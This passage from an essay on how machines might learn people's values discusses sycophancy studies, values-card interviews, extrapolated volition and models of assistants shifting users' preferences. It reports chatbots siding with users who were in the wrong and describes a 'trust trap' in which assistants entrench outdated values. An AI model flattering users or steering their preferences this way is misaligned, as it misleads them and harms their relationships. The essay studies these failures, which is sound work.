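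Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models of 2025 endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

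Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such answers. In two, people imagined being in a quarrel in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of their behaviour.

People who got approval felt more in the right, by 43 to 62 percent in the imagined quarrels and 25 percent in the real ones. They were also 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 50 percent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest. Yet people rated the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were more inclined to come back for advice after receiving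 them. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would be teaching it to give answers that make people less likely to apologise.

No model learned from these ratings during the study, so the claim that ratings have already made chatbots more flattering is an inference, though a plausible one. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, which the researchers say they left out because people often took neutral answers as approval. People may have been avoiding criticism as much as seeking praise, and some of those who discussed a real quarrel may have deserved the approval they got.

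In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but the advice changed their judgement just as much. A learner that relied on their stated distrust would have overestimated how cautious they were.

### Affirmation and rank

People who want a chatbot's approval may want much the same thing as people who want rank. Cheng and colleagues note that people care what others believe about them and what they believe about themselves, particularly whether they are honourable and generous. The people who wanted Armani less after recalling a proud moment may have wanted something similar. In both cases, a learner can try to determine whether a person wants the praise itself or the self-respect it supports.

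Unlike rank, however, approval is not scarce. Only one salesman can be the best in the office, but a chatbot can tell all of them that they are doing well without any of them losing by it. Approval does cause losses when people are quarrelling. If two sisters each ask a chatbot who was right, it may tell both that they were, and each will wait for an apology that the other no longer thinks she owes.

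Approval can also lose value when more people can get it, as the platinum card did. Suppose a chatbot sides with 90 percent of users in the right and, as in the test with the forum posts, 51 percent of those in the wrong. If a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she was right, the chatbot's agreement should raise her estimate only to 64 percent. If a frank friend sides with 90 percent of people in the right and 10 percent of those in the wrong, his agreement should raise it to 90 percent.

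A user who knew how often the chatbot agrees with people might care less for its approval. People in the experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants used such words about equally often for the approving and disapproving chatbots. Many of them probably wanted an honest opinion and thought they had received one. If so, their high ratings rest on a mistake, and a chatbot that learned to flatter them would not be giving them what they wanted. Someone who wanted comfort after a bad day, and knew the chatbot was offering only that, would be making no mistake. A learner could distinguish these two kinds of user by telling people how often it agrees with users and seeing whose ratings fall.

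### Whether people mean what they say they want

A platform could object that people's reactions show what they want, while their survey answers show only how they would like to see themselves. Saying no to an angry tweet in a survey takes no effort, and a questionnaire about values encourages people to describe themselves at their best. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found that when people set up a feed around values they chose, the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feed. This shows how much the two kinds of evidence differ, but not which one to believe.

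Some answers express what users want for other people rather than for themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should put first, and their choices partly reflected concerns about what others should see. Dworkin would call those external preferences. A learner that mistook them for personal tastes might fill a user's feed with articles she mainly wanted other people to read.

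But several results suggest that people mean much of what they say. Participants in the Twitter audit kept asking for tweets that attacked their opponents, which people trying to look tolerant would be unlikely to do, though some may have wanted to look loyal. When Piccardi and colleagues removed most hostile posts, they found no significant change in how much people used X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version of the study, people spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. If people had badly wanted the hostile posts, their use of X would probably have fallen more.

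A wishful answer can still express a real want. Someone who says she wants fewer arguments but starts one every evening resembles Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up with donuts. Her nightly arguments are poor evidence that she doesn't want fewer of them.

The chatbot ratings are a reason not to simply trust people's answers instead. People rated the replies deliberately, after reading them in full, and still gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to apologise. They didn't know how the advice would turn out. A woman who gave the chatbot five stars for taking her side might give it two a month later if her sister still wasn't speaking to her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that people often form a preference only when asked for it, so the wording of the question helps shape the answer.

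## Asking people what lies behind their choices

A feed that asks users whether they want more posts of some kind still doesn't learn why they want them. Some researchers want machines to find out people's reasons and serve the values those people would stand by. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a broad case for this in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that a ranking of someone's preferences records what she chose but not why. A woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

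They don't think written statements of values solve the problem. Someone who proposes "Family Values" as a principle for a chatbot may be worried about children or just declaring her political side. They recommend "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take but leave open which values people hold. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people build sentences but not what they say.

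### Four tests for a value

Suppose Helen wants to earn more than her brother Paul. She has turned down a job she would have enjoyed for one with a higher salary and a grander title. She also refuses to leave a spare key with her neighbours because she suspects they would go through her things. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to tell values from other motives. The table applies them to Helen.

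| Test | Wish to out-earn Paul | Caution about the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of living well, and more than a means | Fails if she only wants her parents' respect, passes if being ahead is part of her idea of a good life | Fails if she only wants to protect her belongings, though a love of privacy could pass |
| It comes from situations she has struggled with, or she accepts it as a reason for acting | Passes if she would give it as her reason | Passes if a neighbour once abused her trust |
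| It does good from many points of view | Fails from Paul's | Care in choosing whom to trust passes, suspicion of honest people fails |
| It improves on an earlier value | Passes if it corrected a habit of underselling herself | Passes if it corrected a habit of trusting everyone |

Edelman and colleagues say the first test excludes "acquiring wealth" because people want wealth for the sake of something else. Much status-seeking would fail for the same reason, and a machine would then look for the purpose the status served. The test also excludes compulsions. If Helen looks up Paul's employer every night and wishes she could stop, she doesn't regard the habit as part of a good life, although a learner that counted clicks might treat it as her main interest.

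Rank passes the first test when people want it for its own sake. The third test may exclude it because Paul loses by it, but his loss doesn't mean that Helen has made a mistake. This exclusion is close to Harsanyi's rule about hostile preferences, except that it is now part of the definition of a value. A machine with no way of recording that Helen cares about beating Paul couldn't explain why she turned down the more enjoyable job.

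### A fifteen-minute interview

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Their main working example is an interview method from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). That paper defines values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

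The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and politics. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. It went as follows:

1. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a son who refused to do his homework, and someone wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.
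2. GPT-4 asked the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If he answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule protected, when he had lived by it himself, or whom he admired for living by it.
3. GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card", which lists what the person pays attention to when choosing. The participant could edit the card.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser.
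5. Where a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the wiser one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for web pages.

PageRank counts indirect support. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the support for A also helps D. On the abortion question, one value, "Informed Autonomy", came from a participant with relevant experience, a woman who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

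Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a card. The process produced a network of 85 values and 100 links. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the outcome was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. People who began with slogans felt as well represented as the rest.

In such an interview, Helen might say that she looks for a job that pays more than Paul's. Asked what good would come of that, she might remember dinners at which her parents asked Paul about his work but never about hers. Her card could then be about being taken seriously, which a machine can help with even if Paul gets a raise.

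The interview could also show what kind of distrust she has. She might say she notices whether people return what they borrow, or whether they are her sort of people. The first answer suggests suspicion, which evidence could change, and the second suggests contempt. But the interview can't establish whether the neighbours are honest, so a machine would still need evidence about how they behave.

### How far the interviewer shapes the answer

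A chatbot that keeps asking Helen for something she cherishes will probably find something. The 97 percent success rate may mean that nearly everyone has such values, or that GPT-4 can write an attractive card about nearly anyone. The participants' approval doesn't settle this, because people may also approve of a card that makes them sound better than they are. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated chatbot replies higher when the replies took their side. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar objection to other methods that learn values from long conversations, which is that it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accepted when the model suggested it.

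The stories have the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback. Writing every story in both directions would help check for this. If most readers say Helen becomes wiser when she stops competing with Paul and takes pride in her work, and most readers of the reverse story also say she becomes wiser, they are responding to the writing.

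A card can also be tested against later choices. If Helen mainly wants her family to take her seriously, she should accept a job that impresses them even if Paul earns more. If she turns it down, the card probably leaves out her rivalry with Paul.

None of the three requests in the trial involved rivalry or distrust between people. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method isn't best suited to situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side wins and the other loses. When participants' values conflicted and no wider value could reconcile them, the researchers left the comparison out, which happened about 4 percent of the time. Helen and Paul can't each earn more than the other, so a trial about siblings' salaries might have to leave out many more comparisons.

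### What Helen would want if she knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a machine should work out people's "coherent extrapolated volition". *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* explains that the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would do this for all of humanity and adopt the wishes on which people converged.

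Helen would probably give the neighbours her key if they had looked after a dozen others without opening a drawer and she knew it. It is harder to predict whether she would still want to overtake Paul, because that depends on which condition matters most. More knowledge might show her that overtaking him would please her for only a month. If she wishes she were less jealous, becoming more like the person she wishes she were would by definition remove the jealousy, but if she is proud of her competitive streak, the same condition could strengthen it. Growing up closer together might not help either, since brothers and sisters often become rivals that way.

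Helen wants to be ahead of Paul, and he may want to be ahead of her. A machine that required convergence would act only on wishes they share, so it would probably set both of these aside anyway, without having found that either person was mistaken.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* questions whether the process would converge, and whether it would reach only one answer if it did. The post also reports that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Edelman and colleagues object that all such idealisations require somebody to decide what counts as full information, which people's preferences don't settle. Helen might think differently about rank after ten years of reflection in a monastery than after ten years on a trading floor, so whoever chose between the two would partly determine her answer.

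### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. Helen's assistant would then have to meet standards for a good assistant that Paul and the neighbours could also accept.

Like a human careers adviser, the AI could help her get a job that pays more than Paul's, whatever her reason for wanting it, but it would refuse to write to Paul's employer about his drinking. It could respect her decision to keep the key, because the house is hers, but refuse to help her spread a rumour that the neighbours steal. It could do all this without deciding whether her rivalry or suspicion is an error, which is a considerable advantage over the other proposals.

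The assistant can't learn from the norms what Helen wants, though. If she asks which of two jobs would suit her better, it has to know whether the grander title matters to her. And norms that are reasonable for each assistant can have bad results when many assistants follow them, as with Frank's job candidates and their expensive suits. If the candidates negotiated, they might agree on a norm that prevented this. But neighbors who distrust newcomers might also agree on norms that suit their suspicion, unless newcomers took part.

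### When she stands by her wish

Suppose Helen learns how briefly success pleases her, thinks about it for months, and concludes that competing with Paul has made her good at her job and that she wouldn't give it up. A machine that waits for people's considered views would then have to treat the rivalry as a value, and the only reason left to discount it would be a moral one.

The reflection may still have been useful. Helen might stop taking dull jobs for titles that Paul never notices, because that part of her behaviour was based on a mistake, but she would keep the rest.

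Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them. They therefore warn against learning from observed behaviour and would instead build machines on principles that people state in advance. This would help where Helen is inconsistent, but she could choose consistently and still be trying to beat Paul.

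Endorsement can't settle as much about distrust, because distrust depends partly on beliefs about what other people would do. Helen may decide that she likes her privacy and would keep the key even if the neighbours were completely trustworthy, and a machine should accept that. She can also decide how wary she wants to be. But if she says she has thought it over and still believes the neighbours would go through her drawers, her approval of the belief doesn't make it true.

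People may also disown wishes that aren't mistakes. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, obedience and speaking up for themselves. If Helen's family taught her that ambition was unbecoming in a girl, she may be ashamed of a wish that Paul would mention with pride. A machine that discarded the wish because she didn't endorse it would be enforcing her family's teaching.

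Her answer may also depend on when the machine asks. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. Helen's rivalry could be any of the first three: a pang when Paul mentions his bonus, a plan for the next five years, or part of who she thinks she is. If it is only a pang, she might endorse it when asked at a family dinner but not the next morning.

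### Wishes with an evolutionary origin

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values differently, as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave us. It counts some of them as maladapted to modern life, such as the love of sugar and fat that now gives people diabetes. In the comments, a reader objects that ambition, hierarchy and dominance are part of human nature too, and that taking values from evolution encourages tribalism. The author replies that the definition covers only what the great majority agree on. This limit would exclude Helen's wish to beat Paul, which Paul doesn't share. It might not exclude a general concern for rank, since most people care about their standing.

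Other writers draw the opposite conclusion, that an evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt a value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the reasoning with an imaginary pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who finds out that she took the pill should conclude that she has no justification for the belief, though it could still be true by coincidence. Similarly, if we hold a value only because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, we lose our justification for thinking it correct. Philosophers have used such arguments against egoism, retribution and favouring our own species.

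If Helen believes that she deserves more than Paul, an argument of this kind could weaken that belief. But if she simply enjoys being ahead, she isn't claiming anything that the argument could undermine, just as someone who learns why people evolved to like sugar still likes it. Evolution may well have made people too suspicious of outsiders, but the neighbours' record with other people's keys is much better evidence of whether they can be trusted than the history of the species.

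Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and warn that a machine might apply them too widely. If it learned to reject beliefs that come from tribal instincts, it might also reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. For example, it might explain away Helen's loyalty to her brother along with her rivalry with him.

They therefore want machines to err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, and to let people correct them. A wrong change could make a safe machine dangerous, but a right one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous machine safe. By this reasoning, a theory about the origin of Helen's rivalry shouldn't be enough for a machine to stop counting it.

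### Preferences that the machine changes

Kanwal and Tran turn reflective endorsement into a formal constraint. They measure how dissatisfied a person would be with what has happened, judged by her preferences at the end, and require the machine to keep this below a set limit. But a machine could meet the requirement by changing her preferences. If Helen's assistant spends a year telling her how she compares with Paul, she may be glad of the comparisons by the end.

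They therefore also limit how far the machine may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose Helen's concern for rank is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by the end of the year it would reach 0.35 without the assistant but 0.6 with it. The assistant would have moved her by 0.25, so a limit of 0.1 would forbid this. Another constraint forbids the machine from making her factual errors worse, as it might if it kept reporting burglaries without mentioning that they were becoming rarer.

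Kanwal and Tran criticise *Full-Stack Alignment* for offering no mechanism for achieving what it recommends. Their own constraints depend on questions they leave open, including how to measure a preference and how to estimate what it would have become. They also concede that a comparison with no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination. If Helen despises her neighbours, a strict limit on influence would protect her contempt too.

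An assistant can also do harm by holding people to what they used to value. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk mathematically. In the simplest version, three things happen in each period:

- the person moves a share w of the way towards the values that best suit her surroundings;
- she also moves a share α of the way towards the assistant's record of her values;
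- the record moves a share λ of the way towards the values she now holds.

If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by

(v/w) · (1 + α/λ)

Suppose Helen's street is becoming safer, so that the sensible level of suspicion falls by 1 point a month on a 100-point scale. With w at 0.1 and no assistant, she stays 10 points too suspicious. With an assistant whose α and λ are both 0.1, she stays 20 points too suspicious, and if α is 0.5 instead, 60 points.

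The gap between Helen and the assistant's record is v/λ, or 10 points, however strongly the assistant influences her. The assistant therefore seems to understand her just as well when it does more harm, so she has no more reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which a person and her assistant agree with each other while both lose touch with their surroundings. Updating the record faster reduces the harm. With α and λ both at 0.5, Helen is 20 points too suspicious instead of 60.

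These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has measured how strongly real assistants pull people towards their past values. The model also assumes that one set of values suits the surroundings best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but in the formula, someone who resisted an unjust society would count as behind.

A values card is a record of this kind. If Helen approved hers five years ago, when burglars were active in her street, an assistant that still follows it may keep reminding her why she locks the neighbours out. The assistant could interview her again, but it would have had five years to influence her answers. An interviewer unconnected to the assistant would avoid part of that problem, and could begin by telling her how the neighbours have treated other people's keys.
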